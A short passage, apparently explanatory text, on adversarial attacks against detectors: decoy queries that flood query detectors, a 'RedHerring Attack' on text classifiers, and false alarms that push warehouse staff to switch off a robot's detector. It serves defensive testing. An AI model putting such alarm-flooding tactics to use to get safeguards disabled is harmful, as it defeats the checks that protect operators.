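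*RedHerring Attack* demonstrated the same idea on text classifiers, and Lee and colleagues expect attackers to flood query detectors with similar but harmless images, which their second check is meant to filter out. A robot would need a comparable safeguard, such as a rule to report a suspicious pattern far from its path and slow down rather than stop. This rule would be risky if the robot misjudged which objects matter.

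False alarms can also make a real attack easier, because staff may switch off a detector that stops a warehouse robot 20 times in a morning. A detector test for robots should therefore include patterns designed to cause alarms, and should report how long these patterns can keep the robot from working.
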